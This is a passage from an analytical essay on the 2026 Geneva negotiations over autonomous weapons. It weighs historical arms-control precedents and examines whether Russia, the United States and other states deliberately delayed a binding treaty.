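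States that join a ban may also leave it if a hostile neighbour does not join. ThePrint notes that several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

The table compares the position at the end of 2026 with that at the start of the talks.

| | Ban on developing and owning | Ban on use against people | Two-tier approach |
|---|---|---|---|
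| Can states define it? | Mixed: they have an agreed definition, but it covers weapons that many of them own | Little changed: attacks on occupied vehicles remain the hard case | Easier, though "control" is still vague |
| Can anyone detect a breach? | Much harder: a module or an update can convert a drone | Little changed: investigators always needed the attacker's records | Little changed, but launch logs could help |
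| Will users accept it? | Harder: they would lose weapons they now depend on | Somewhat harder: few known attacks, but more munitions designed to hit soldiers | Easier for weak rules, still doubtful for binding ones |
| Would it matter without them? | Less than before, because production has spread | Probably some effect through reputation and exports | Very little in its present form |

### Whether deployment closed the window

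According to one common argument, states could have agreed on a ban while few autonomous weapons existed, but armies have since deployed them so widely that they will never give them up, and a treaty without those armies is worthless. The ICRC (2026) warns more cautiously that the risks "will be far harder to contain" once the weapons are widely deployed. Campaigners take this as a reason to hurry, though an opponent could just as easily use it to argue for giving up on a ban.

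An early ban on owning autonomous weapons might have attracted many states that had none, but it is doubtful that the main producers would ever have joined. The United States adopted a policy allowing autonomous weapons in 2012, before the talks began, and Israel had been selling the Harpy for years. Either country could block any proposal in Geneva.

AI terminal guidance is now common in Ukraine, and weapons that could choose their own targets probably are too, but confirmed autonomous attacks are uncommon. Wide deployment is therefore a much stronger argument against a ban on owning these weapons than against a ban on letting them attack people.

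How much an army would have to give up under each ban varies in the same way. An army that agreed not to use an autonomous mode against people could keep its drones, its crews and its terminal guidance. But if Russian jamming and the shortage of pilots push Ukraine towards drones that search for soldiers by themselves, a ban on that use will also require a large sacrifice. Such a ban still looks possible but is likely to become harder to agree, and it is the proposal that the Geneva experts have left off their agenda.

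No government is publicly known to have turned against a treaty after buying the weapons, and the United States and Russia objected to one before AI-guided drones were in mass use. This also weakens the argument, which depends on deployment having changed governments' positions.

### What the counts of supporters measure

Support for negotiations grew during the very years in which use spread. Campaigners often quote four figures for this, and they measure different things.

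| States | Date | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | September 2025 | Said the draft elements were a sufficient basis for negotiating "an instrument" |
| 76 | September 2026 | Had said so by then, alone or in a group |
| 98 | November 2026 | Supported a legally binding instrument or were open to one |
| 163 | 2026 | Voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons |

Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the campaign's monitoring project, shows how the number of states supporting that work grew. Four more states joined by the end of 2025, 26 took the same position in March 2026, and another four signed a joint statement in September. The March increase included a statement on behalf of the African parties to the convention, so one group's decision may account for much of it. The 26 states did change their position,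 but their governments may not have reconsidered the matter separately.

The 76 states endorsed drafts from before the final cuts of September 2026. Some of them had not explicitly supported a legally binding result, and six are not parties to the convention.

The figure of 98 comes from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count at the midpoint of the Review Conference. "Support" is probably too strong for those that were only open to a binding protocol. Automated Decision Research counts 130, but that includes every state that has expressed general support since its monitoring began. Many states may not have spoken by the middle of that week, so the difference doesn't mean that 32 changed their minds.

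The 163 votes reported in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* are the weakest evidence of support for a ban. The equivalent resolution a year earlier asked the Geneva group to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiation" and launched no treaty talks. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), 156 states voted for that earlier resolution, five voted against and eight abstained. The other 24 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so the rise of seven votes could reflect little more than higher attendance.

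Even with these reservations, the increase from 42 to 76 suggests that battlefield use did not make governments in general give up on rules. It may even have helped the case for rules by making the danger easier to picture. But most of the increase came from states not known to use these weapons. Opponents also take a disproportionately large part in the talks. Automated Decision Research found that, of the 26 countries that spoke most often at the March 2026 session, 13 supported a legally binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.

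## Whether earlier weapons were limited before or after they were used

Governments have limited some weapons after their armies used them, so it is wrong to assume, as the argument that deployment has made it too late for a ban does, that limits must come before use. States outlawed the use of poison gas after a war in which both sides had fired it in huge quantities, and most states gave up anti-personnel mines after armies had laid hundreds of millions of them. Some early limits, however, failed once the weapon became useful.

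The weaker claim that early limits are easier to agree on or more likely to last could still be right. Testing it means asking the same questions about each case: how widely armies had already used the weapon, how useful it was to them, how easy it was to define, whether its main users joined the agreement, and whether they later complied.

### Balloons and blinding lasers

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, governments agreed not to drop projectiles or explosives from balloons, or by similar means, for five years. Hardly any army had tried to. A second conference renewed the declaration in 1907, but France, Germany, Japan and Russia, which had all joined the first version, did not ratify the new one. The law professor Sean Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, notes that the 1907 declaration is technically still in force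 and that it did not significantly restrict bombing in later wars. (He is not the Watts who works with Bode.)

The four countries stayed out several years before any war in which bombers mattered. The most likely reason is that governments now expected aircraft to be valuable, because airships had improved since 1899 and the first powered aeroplanes had flown. If so, this limit failed because of what armies hoped to do with aircraft, before they had much experience of using them.

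The ban on blinding lasers has a much better record. In October 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol against using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. The US Army reportedly had at least ten laser systems in development then, and most major powers were thought to have programmes, though these were apparently aimed mainly at optical sensors. No state had used a permanently blinding laser in armed conflict as of 2015, according to law professor Rebecca Crootof's *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, published that year.

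Agreement still took two decades. According to a legal memorandum in the ICRC's casebook, Sweden failed to get a ban in the original CCW negotiations and twice more in 1988. The ICRC then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the medical and legal questions. The United States resisted regulation until 1995, when it changed its position.

Armies gave up very little under the protocol. They kept lasers for measuring distances and marking targets, and they may still use a laser that blinds someone as a side effect. They may also use lasers designed to kill, a distinction that Crootof calls "morally bizarre". Soldiers can also use dazzlers, which blind an enemy only temporarily.

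The ban is also easy to avoid because its wording depends on what the maker designed the laser to do. A government could build a powerful laser for use against sensors and say, perhaps truthfully, that it was not meant to blind people. The Geneva characterization of autonomous weapons does not depend on the maker's purpose, so it covers much more of what armies already own.

### Poison gas, limited before and after

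States limited gas weapons twice, first before armies had used them much and again after they had used them on a large scale. Another declaration of 1899 prohibited projectiles whose only purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine at Ypres from cylinders, which the declaration's wording did not cover because they were not projectiles. Gas shells soon followed, and all the main armies on the Western Front used them.

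The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of gas in war but let states keep stocks, and many reserved the right to retaliate. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also banned making and owning chemical weapons, with international inspections. These later limits have held much better, though not completely. The main armies in Europe did not use gas against each other in the Second World War. But Italy had already used it in Ethiopia, Japan used it in China, Iraq used it against Iran in the 1980s, and Syria used it in its civil war.

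Watts attributes the success largely to disappointment with gas. The First World War had shown that it could terrify soldiers or slow them down but was unlikely to win a war, especially against prepared troops. Fear of retaliation probably mattered too. Lena Trabucco, who studies military law at the University of Copenhagen, gives more credit to the 1993 convention's strong institutions and to the taboo around gas. She contrasts the convention with the older rule against expanding bullets, which has weak enforcement.

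These explanations are compatible, but only the first concerns timing. It reverses the usual argument, because experience with gas made governments more willing to give it up. Experience in Ukraine has mostly made them less willing to give up terminal guidance, because armies found that it worked.

### Submarines and the rules nobody followed

German submarines sank merchant ships without warning in the First World War. The American delegation to the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 received about 400,000 letters and telegrams calling for restraint in the use of submarines and 4,000 supporting their free use. Elihu Root, an American delegate, drafted rules under which a warship had to stop and search a merchant ship before seizing it, and could not destroy it until everyone aboard was safe. A submarine that could not follow these rules had to let the ship go.

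The treaty containing Root's rules never took effect. At a conference in 1930, Britain, which had a large surface fleet to protect, argued for banning submarines. The United States supported a ban this time, but Japan and others objected, and the conference settled for rules based on the earlier draft. A 1936 agreement restated the rules, and more governments ratified it. No major naval power followed the rules in the Second World War. The Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken them but did not punish him for it.

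Although everyone knew what a submarine was and the main users had accepted the rules, the rules failed because a crew could obey them only by giving up the submarine's main advantage. A submarine that surfaces to search a ship is visible and easy to hit, and it has little room for the other ship's crew. W. Hays Parks, a military lawyer whom Watts cites, thought the rules were meant to make submarines obsolete after governments had failed to ban them. A rule requiring every drone to keep a live link to its operator would have a similar weakness when an enemy jams the signal.

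### Mines and cluster munitions

Anti-personnel mines were among the most widely used weapons of the twentieth century, and by the 1990s they were killing or injuring more than 10,000 people a year. The parties to the CCW could agree only on tighter rules, adopted in 1996, such as requiring mines to be detectable and some kinds to deactivate themselves.

In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel mines. In December 1997, 122 countries signed it. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), a newsletter article that draws on the ban campaign's annual *Landmine Monitor*, 94 countries have since finished destroying their stockpiles, which held more than 55 million mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

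The treaty on cluster munitions followed a similar course. These are bombs or shells that scatter many small explosives. Some of the explosives fail to go off on landing and kill civilians later. The United States dropped hundreds of millions of them during the Vietnam War. In 2006 Israel used as many as 4.6 million in southern Lebanon, and unexploded ones killed perhaps 265 civilians over the next three years. Norway then started talks outside the CCW that produced a ban in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and Israel did not join. Many NATO members could join because the treaty lets their forces fight alongside allies that still use cluster munitions.

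Both campaigns left the CCW after a single failed review conference, as World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* notes, while the campaign on autonomous weapons has stayed much longer. The treaties they gained by leaving were stronger, but fewer of the weapons' main users joined them.

*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a comment in the Yale Law Journal, recommends the other route and uses the 1996 mine rules as its model. But those rules required little. Watts thinks the CCW's mine protocols add hardly anything to what a scrupulous army would already do to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and lawyers have made much the same criticism of the Geneva text of September 2026.

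Mines slow an attacker down, so fewer soldiers can hold a long front. But a 1996 ICRC study questioned whether the benefits of anti-personnel mines, as distinct from anti-vehicle mines, outweighed the drawbacks for the army that laid them. Governments far from any hostile border had little reason to disagree.

### Why five countries left the mine treaty

On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the mine treaty (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). They wrote in a joint statement that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had significantly increased (Polish Ministry of National Defence, *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*). They wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" to use new weapons if necessary.

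Finland left on similar grounds. *Statement by President of the Republic of Finland Alexander Stubb* said that the country faced no immediate military threat. But Finland has a long border with Russia, which is not a party to the treaty, and Stubb said Finns had seen how Russia wages war. The withdrawal took effect on 10 January 2026 and allowed Finland to start planning to bring mines back, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*. Poland's withdrawal, the last of the five, took effect on 20 February.

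These governments thought mines had become more valuable militarily to countries near Russia, and a neighbour outside the treaty could use mines against them. They were not protecting weapons they had invested in. Finland had destroyed well over a million mines by 2015, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website, and would have to acquire new ones. A limit that a government accepts in a peaceful decade can therefore become a military disadvantage later, whether or not its army had used the weapon before.

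Ukraine has gone further in practice. It told the UN it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow, and *Landmine Monitor* found that Ukrainian forces had used anti-personnel mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026).

The damage to the mine treaty is mostly regional so far. The treaty still has 162 parties, and Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga recently joined. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured 6,929 people in 2025, the most in five years, but about half were in Myanmar and Syria, so the rise is weak evidence of the withdrawals' effect. Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty (Amnesty International, 2025).

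The table compares the cases. The entries on military value are rough judgements, and governments often disagreed about them at the time.

| Limit | Use beforehand | Military value | Definition | Main users | Later compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping explosives from balloons, 1899 and 1907 | Almost none | Low at first, very high once aircraft improved | Easy | Several joined in 1899 but not in 1907 | Bombing became routine |
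| Gas projectiles, 1899 | Very little | Unknown | Easy, but left out cylinders | Most European powers joined | Collapsed in the First World War |
| Gas, 1925 and 1993 | Very heavy | Limited against prepared troops | Fairly easy | Most eventually joined | Good, with serious breaches |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1922 to 1936 | Heavy | Very high | Easy | Accepted the 1936 rules | Ignored in the Second World War |
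| Blinding lasers, 1995 | None known of the banned type | Low, since armies had alternatives | Clear but narrow | Many joined | No known breach by 2015 |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | Very heavy | Moderate, higher on a threatened border | Fairly easy | United States, Russia and China stayed out | Mostly good among members, but five left and Ukraine has used mines |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Heavy | High against spread-out or moving targets | Fairly easy | United States, Russia and China stayed out | Lithuania left |

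### The dispute over the laser precedent

Campaigners have an obvious reason to cite the laser ban, since it came early and has held. Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memorandum to CCW delegates, presented it as a model for banning fully autonomous weapons, which the memorandum said did not yet exist.

Crootof answered that the two cases have almost nothing in common. Combining her own historical research with Watts's, she listed twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. It helps, for example, if the weapon is ineffective, if armies have other means to the same end, if they have not yet adopted the weapon, if the ban's scope is clear and if others can identify violations. She found that only one condition, public campaigning, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. The other eleven were irrelevant, inconclusive or unfavourable.

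They also disagreed about timing, with Human Rights Watch thinking a ban could still come before the weapons and Crootof saying armies were already using them. Crootof was right by the definition that states adopted in 2026, because the Harpy, which fits it, was already on sale. Even in 2013, it was too late for a preventive ban on every weapon in that definition, but a ban on autonomous attacks on people could still have been preventive, since no such attack had been reported.

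Human Rights Watch acknowledged that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, and concluded that this made a ban even more urgent. That is a fair reason to want a ban, but it doesn't make states more likely to accept one, and Crootof's objection was about what states would accept.

Her list has weaknesses too, because the twelve conditions overlap and nobody has established how much each one matters. Most states banned mines, although mines badly failed at least one condition because armies everywhere had adopted them. One of her findings is also partly out of date. In *The Killer Robots Are Here*, a longer article from the same year, Crootof (2015) complained that nobody had offered a coherent legal definition of autonomy in weapons. States now have a common description, though they have not agreed what a ban should cover.

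Crootof thought states might regulate autonomous weapons even though they would not prohibit them. She wanted a framework treaty, with later protocols on problems such as accountability and the spread of the weapons.

A commentary on the legal website Just Security argues that the ban on blinding lasers rests partly on the belief that doctors can do nothing for the blinded, which medical progress may disprove. A ban on a specific technology can outlast the facts that justified it, and so can arguments about autonomous weapons that depend on how badly software recognises targets today.

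Some scholars who favour regulation also think the campaign's strategy borrows too much from the campaigns on lasers and mines. Campaigners against those weapons could describe the harm in a few words, and opponents of mines could show photographs of people who had lost limbs. Autonomy causes no characteristic wound, and because engineers can add it to many weapons, campaigners can't point to one object and ask governments to give it up. The objection that a weapon cannot tell civilians from soldiers applied well to mines, but it will be weaker against autonomous weapons if recognition software improves.

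These scholars would base the case on human dignity and ask for a duty to keep human control instead of a ban. They would also try to introduce majority voting in the CCW. The September 2026 text refers to human control, but states deleted its reference to ethical considerations. The CCW still decides by consensus.

### Timing compared with military value

The table does not show that early limits worked better. Of the three limits that came before significant use, only the laser ban held. Of the four that came after heavy use, the submarine rules failed and the other three have held at least in part. The table leaves out the 1980 CCW protocol on weapons that injure with fragments, such as glass, that X-rays cannot detect. It would count as another early success, though armies had never used such weapons widely and saw no special advantage in them. Adding it makes two successes in four early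 cases, so the result depends heavily on which cases one includes.

Military value fits the record better than whether a weapon had already been used. The rules on aircraft and submarines failed, and both were among the most important weapons of the century. States gave up undetectable fragments easily and blinding lasers after long argument. Watts, who examines a larger set of cases, lists six features of weapons that affect whether states accept limits, and considers effectiveness probably the most important. States have sometimes found it easier to limit weapons they had not yet deployed, but he calls that connection tenuous.

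Judging a weapon's usefulness in hindsight risks circular reasoning. Gas looked useful enough in 1915 for every major army to adopt it, and it is now considered ineffective partly because armies later managed without it. A proper test would compare estimates of a weapon's value made before the ban with what happened afterwards. The sample also leaves out weapons that governments quietly chose not to build, which might include the most successful cases of early restraint.

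The timing of a limit is also hard to separate from the weapon's value, because governments often learn what a weapon is worth by using it. A government that signs early may not know what it is giving up, and may change its mind when it finds out, as France and Germany seem to have done over aircraft. If the limit comes later, governments know better what they would give up, but those with the most to lose can stay out, as they did with mines. On this reading, waiting can make it easier or harder to limit a weapon, depending on what governments learn from using it.

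Watts (2016), in *Autonomous weapons*, applied his list to these weapons and thought states were unlikely to agree on a meaningful treaty soon. A main reason was that nobody yet knew how effective the weapons were. The war in Ukraine has since removed much of that uncertainty for terminal guidance, which armies would now be very reluctant to give up. It has shown far less about drones that choose their own targets, and the one reported test of them against soldiers had modest results. If a weapon's military value matters more than whether it has already been used, a limit on those drones may depend more on whether they clearly outperform drones with a person in charge than on how many armies own them.

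## Whether delay was a deliberate strategy

If governments learn a weapon's value by using it, a government that expects to gain from the weapon has a reason to delay a treaty until it has used it. Many campaigners believe that Russia, the United States and a few others have deliberately drawn out the Geneva talks while their armies made using the weapons routine. The pattern looks suspicious because several of the states most opposed to binding rules build or use these weapons, and the talks have lasted thirteen years.

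Deliberate delay and slow procedure can produce the same pattern, though. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News attributed Russia's obstruction in November 2026 to a wish for "a freer hand" to develop autonomous weapons, and said the United States wanted the same. A government can want that freedom without caring whether people come to see the weapons as normal.

### Three explanations for slow talks

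The delay may simply be a by-product of governments' disagreements about the law and about which weapons are at issue, since the consensus rule lets any party hold up the rest. If so, a state's objections would reflect its real concerns, and it would drop them when a new draft or new facts answered them. States that want a treaty would also cause some of the delay, since they disagree with one another too.

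A state may instead delay as a hedge, because its officials don't yet know how useful the weapons will be or whether a rival will build better ones. Such a state would probably keep talking and accept non-binding principles, but resist deadlines, legal obligations and limits on development. Its reason for delaying doesn't depend on anyone using the weapons in the meantime. It might even come to favour a treaty if it fell behind its rivals.

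Campaigners accuse states of prolonging the talks so that the use of autonomous weapons would become normal. This is true of a state only if it prefers to have no rule, expects growing use to strengthen its position, and prolongs the talks for that reason. Officials of such a state would tend to defend the weapons' use in public, or at least treat it as ordinary. Their argument should also shift over the years, from saying it is too early for rules while the weapons are rare to saying it is too late once they are common.

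The motive is the hardest part to establish, because a request for more time fits all three explanations. It is also unclear why a state that wanted no rule would prolong the talks when it could have ended them. The GGE needed the consent of Russia, the United States and Israel to continue, and they gave it every time. They may have done so because ending the talks would have pushed other states to write a treaty elsewhere, as they did with mines. Keeping those states in Geneva would be a deliberate use of delay, but its purpose would be to prevent a treaty, and it would work even if nobody ever fired an autonomous weapon.

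In a 2016 article, the political scientist Alan Bloomfield called states that resist in this way norm antipreneurs, the opposite of the norm entrepreneurs who campaign for a new standard. He argued that antipreneurs start with an advantage because they only have to keep things as they are, while their opponents have to persuade most of the world to change. A forum that works by consensus increases this advantage. The term fits Russia, the United States, Israel and India fairly well, but it doesn't show their motives, since a government can defend the existing order because it sincerely thinks the existing law is good.

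### Russia's objections to the agenda and to the word "negotiate"

In a working paper for the GGE's first meeting in November 2017, Russia said the main problem in discussing autonomous weapons was the lack of working examples. It also said existing humanitarian law was sufficient. In later papers, it argued that automation could reduce harm to civilians by making attacks more accurate.

The complaint about missing examples was reasonable in 2017. By the spring of 2025, Russia was reportedly launching dozens of drones a day that may choose their own targets. If the lack of examples had been the real obstacle, Russia should have become more willing to negotiate, but it did not. This is good evidence that Russia has reasons beyond the ones it has stated. It doesn't show what those reasons are, but an obvious possibility is that Russia's army depends on such drones in the war and doesn't want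 limits on them now.

Russia has also obstructed the meetings themselves. In November 2018, according to campaigners, its delegation bargained down the GGE's time for the following year from ten days to seven. In March 2022, less than two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it refused to let the Group adopt an agenda, complaining about travel restrictions on its experts, and delegates had to meet informally. At the parties' annual meeting in November 2024, Russia blocked the rules of procedure. Delegates lost much of a day before again meeting informally, with the public livestream switched off, according to Stop Killer Robots' *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024).

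These disputes have made the convention an unattractive place to work. The annual meeting of November 2025 lasted 31 minutes. Few delegations wanted to chair the next conference, which Varella (2025) found unsurprising in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, given how often some states had used procedure to prevent debate.

But much of the procedural trouble is about Ukraine. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) describes two other CCW meetings, one on mines and booby traps and one on explosives left behind after wars. Both stalled on 12 and 13 November 2026, just before the Review Conference. Russia would not accept either agenda unless observers spoke only at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted assurance that the whole observer segment would stop if any state complained.

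Russia was targeting the European Union, an observer since 1995, whose representatives have often used their speaking time to condemn the invasion. Ireland and the United States objected to the conditions, which Ireland called "a prospective veto" over what observers said. Both meetings ended without an agenda. Since neither was about autonomous weapons, Russia would probably have started this dispute even if nobody had proposed a treaty on them. The American objection also suggests that Russia and the United States were not coordinating their tactics, at least on procedure.

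The Review Conference gives better evidence of deliberate delay on autonomous weapons. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. On the last day, it "repeatedly took the floor" with objections and minor amendments, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately filibustering and not working in good faith. Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's article, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), found no Russian response in the article.

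The argument over wording in the final hours reveals more than the filibuster does. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about two in the morning the chair's screen showed a text that left the new instrument's legal force undecided. Russia still refused it, reportedly because it contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Both were gone by half past three. Russia can't have been objecting to a binding treaty at that point, because the text no longer guaranteed one. The second phrase also nearly matches "prohibitions or restrictions" in the convention's own full title.

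Delegates heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions to accept any negotiations. Løvold, of Lex International, which supports a treaty, thinks this may have been gamesmanship. The parties had set the conference date a year in advance, so Moscow had plenty of time to send instructions.

This evidence makes it likely that Russia slowed the talks on purpose. It fits the normalization claim less well than it first appears to, because such conduct may drive the treaty's supporters out of the forum. A government that wanted another decade of harmless discussion would take more care to keep the talks going. Russia has also shown little interest in getting autonomous attacks accepted, and no Russian official is known to have publicly defended one.

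### The American request for five more years

The United States has mostly argued about the form rules should take. In December 2021 its delegates proposed a nonbinding code of conduct. In February 2023 the State Department launched a political declaration on the military use of AI, which dozens of governments later endorsed. That year the United States and several allies also drafted a list of prohibitions based on existing law. According to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the United States would largely leave each state to impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law.

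American officials under several presidents have argued that existing law is enough and that automated targeting can spare civilians. Someone who believes the second claim has a respectable reason to resist a ban, since it could lead to more civilian deaths. The claim is hard to test while armies keep their records secret, but officials believed it before drone budgets grew large, and nothing suggests that they invented it to gain time.

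This record doesn't quite meet the first condition of the normalization claim, that the state prefers no rule. The United States has wanted weak rules that allow autonomous weapons if their users take certain precautions. In a sense it does want the weapons to become normal, but it has argued for that openly.

The US proposal of November 2026 is harder to explain in this way. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites an NPR report that the United States asked for five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who took part in the negotiations on cluster munitions, dismissed this, telling the Guardian that governments can negotiate a whole treaty in fifteen months.

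On 22 October, a coalition of 50 states had proposed that an expert group meet three times in 2027, for 25 days in all, and deliver a draft protocol that year. At the GGE's usual ten days a year, the American plan would have given delegates 50 days of meetings, twice as many, but over five years instead of one. A government that thought the subject needed more discussion could have asked for more days each year.

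Optional guidelines don't usually take five years to write, and the United States had issued its own declaration in 2023 without years of multilateral talks. American officials therefore seem to have wanted the extra time, or at least not to have minded it. They could have been hedging, because by 2031 the Pentagon would know far more about what its new weapons could do, or they could have been planning to let use of the weapons become normal. We can't tell which from the proposal alone, and officials might also have asked for five years just to have something to concede.

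The Americans settled for a two-year mandate, which is an odd concession if their whole strategy depended on gaining time, although the mandate leaves them free to refuse a binding result in 2028. The diplomats who accused Russia of bad faith told the Guardian that the American delegates had been looking for a way to reach consensus. American officials also said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons that week. The US government would have had little reason to bring this up if it hoped to make such control seem outdated.

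### What Russia and the United States had removed in September

Human Rights Watch does not say whether Russia or the United States insisted on each cut to the experts' text in September 2026, so nobody outside the talks can use a particular deletion as evidence against either country. The cuts might still reveal more than speeches do, since they show which words the objectors would not accept.

| Removed from the text | Why a state might want this |
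|---|---|
| References to design and development | It wants to keep its research free of limits, as a hedge |
| International law beyond humanitarian law, including human rights law | It disagrees about which law governs attacks in war |
| Ethical considerations | It thinks a legal text should contain only law, or it wants no moral stigma on the weapons |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability | It thinks the terms are too vague or too demanding, or it wants fewer checks on how it uses the weapons |

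The last two rows come closest to the normalization claim. A weapon becomes ordinary more easily if no official text contains an ethical objection to it and outsiders can't reconstruct how it chose its targets. But each cut also has an innocent explanation. The CCW is a humanitarian-law treaty, so a lawyer could reasonably want to leave human rights law and ethics for other forums.

Some of the technical terms were also disputed long before the last week. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, describes an online meeting on 28 January at which the chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented a revised draft to observers. Some complained that the draft already lacked the language on predictability, traceability and reliability that states had previously agreed. Others said that it only recommended legal reviews, testing and training when it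 should require them. They also disliked a paragraph that would have let states develop and acquire prohibited weapons to train with and to work out countermeasures.

In den Bosch, who supports an agreement, had borrowed that exception from the treaty on cluster munitions. He was trying to narrow the differences between states before the formal sessions. A chair who needs everyone's consent has to guess what the most reluctant governments will accept, and may weaken a draft before those governments ask. The consensus rule would therefore have weakened the final text somewhat even if no government had a strategy of delay.

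Russia and the United States also accepted a definition that covers many drones already in service. A government counting on those drones to seem ordinary should have fought hard against it. But the definition carries few obligations, so accepting it may have seemed a minor concession.

### China, India and Israel

China has sounded more favourable to a ban than the other large military powers, but it defined the weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover very little. In April 2018 its delegation said China would support a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. A Chinese working paper then defined such weapons by five features: they are lethal, they act without human intervention at any point, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn from their surroundings in ways that can exceed what people expected.

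Few armies would want a weapon that met China's definition, and humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons. Even the Harpy falls outside the definition, because it does not learn. China could therefore have joined the ban it proposed without giving up any useful weapon. In 2022 it added a distinction between unacceptable and acceptable autonomous weapons, which would still have allowed most weapons an army might buy.

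A narrow definition lets a state appear to support a treaty while keeping its options open. It might also help make other autonomous weapons respectable, since a ban on the worst kind implies that the rest are acceptable. But the normalization claim requires that a state prolonged the talks, and there is little sign that China did. China joined the consensus on the much broader definition of September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, the Guardian listed China and Iran among the states that supported a new protocol at the Review Conference or were willing to accept one. China may have expected Russia and the United States to block the protocol, in which case it could express willingness without expecting to be bound.

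India's ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the early GGE talks in 2017 and 2018, when the Group drew up the first guiding principles. But in 2023, India was one of the few countries that voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, which mainly asked the UN Secretary-General to collect governments' views. Indian diplomats argued that a binding instrument would be premature and that the subject belonged in the CCW. They have also worried that new rules could widen the technological gap between countries.

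The last reason seems to be a hedge by a country that is still catching up. India has disputed borders with China, which has a larger drone industry, and with Pakistan, which supports a treaty. It might well fear a rule that took effect after China had developed the weapons but before India had. If so, delay would give India time for its own research, whether or not other armies were using the weapons in the meantime. India reportedly used Israeli-made Harops against Pakistani air defences in May 2025, but there is no sign that its diplomats have cited that use as a reason not to have a treaty.

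Israel's position has changed least. Its delegates have long argued that existing law is enough and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. They have also tried to keep the definition of autonomous weapons narrow.

Israel has a commercial and military interest in avoiding binding rules, but it has less need for delay than any other country. In 2014 its officials could already have cited the Harpy to argue that autonomous weapons were an accepted part of war. According to accounts of the November conference, Israel was an opponent, but Russia used up the time.

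### How the treaty's supporters added to the delay

The states that want a treaty have accepted a forum in which their opponents have a veto, and they have kept renewing its mandate. Their concessions on the last night of the Review Conference show what this cost them. Løvold records the successive proposals for what the experts would be asked to produce:

- a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain;
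- an ordinary protocol;
- an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol";
- an instrument with binding and non-binding elements, and no such presumption;
- an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions;
- "an instrument".

Earlier in the week, a clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states had wanted one within a year. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico, whose report Stanciuc cites, that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, all strong supporters, softened their positions in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Another diplomat told Reuters that the military powers had imposed many obstacles but that a protocol "remains a possibility", according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

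Ireland's diplomats helped to produce a two-year delay because they judged that a weak mandate was better than none, and nobody suspects Ireland of wanting to make autonomous weapons normal. Enough parties were ready to negotiate that, at least on paper, a majority could have called a separate conference instead. But the main users of the weapons might have stayed away, and many governments would rather wait for a treaty that includes Russia and the United States than sign one that doesn't.

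Some of the supporters were also less committed than the counts suggest. France and Germany signed the coalition's call for a strict negotiating mandate on 22 October. A month later, according to Politico, France was asking for a "hybrid document", partly binding and partly not, and Germany for an "international instrument". Diplomats also named Britain, South Korea, Japan and Türkiye among the states resisting binding rules. Ukraine's army uses AI-guided drones more heavily than almost any other, but the Guardian reported that Ukraine was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. These positions don't divide neatly by whether a state uses autonomous weapons, although the normalization claim would lead us to expect users to stall the talks and non-users to want faster progress.

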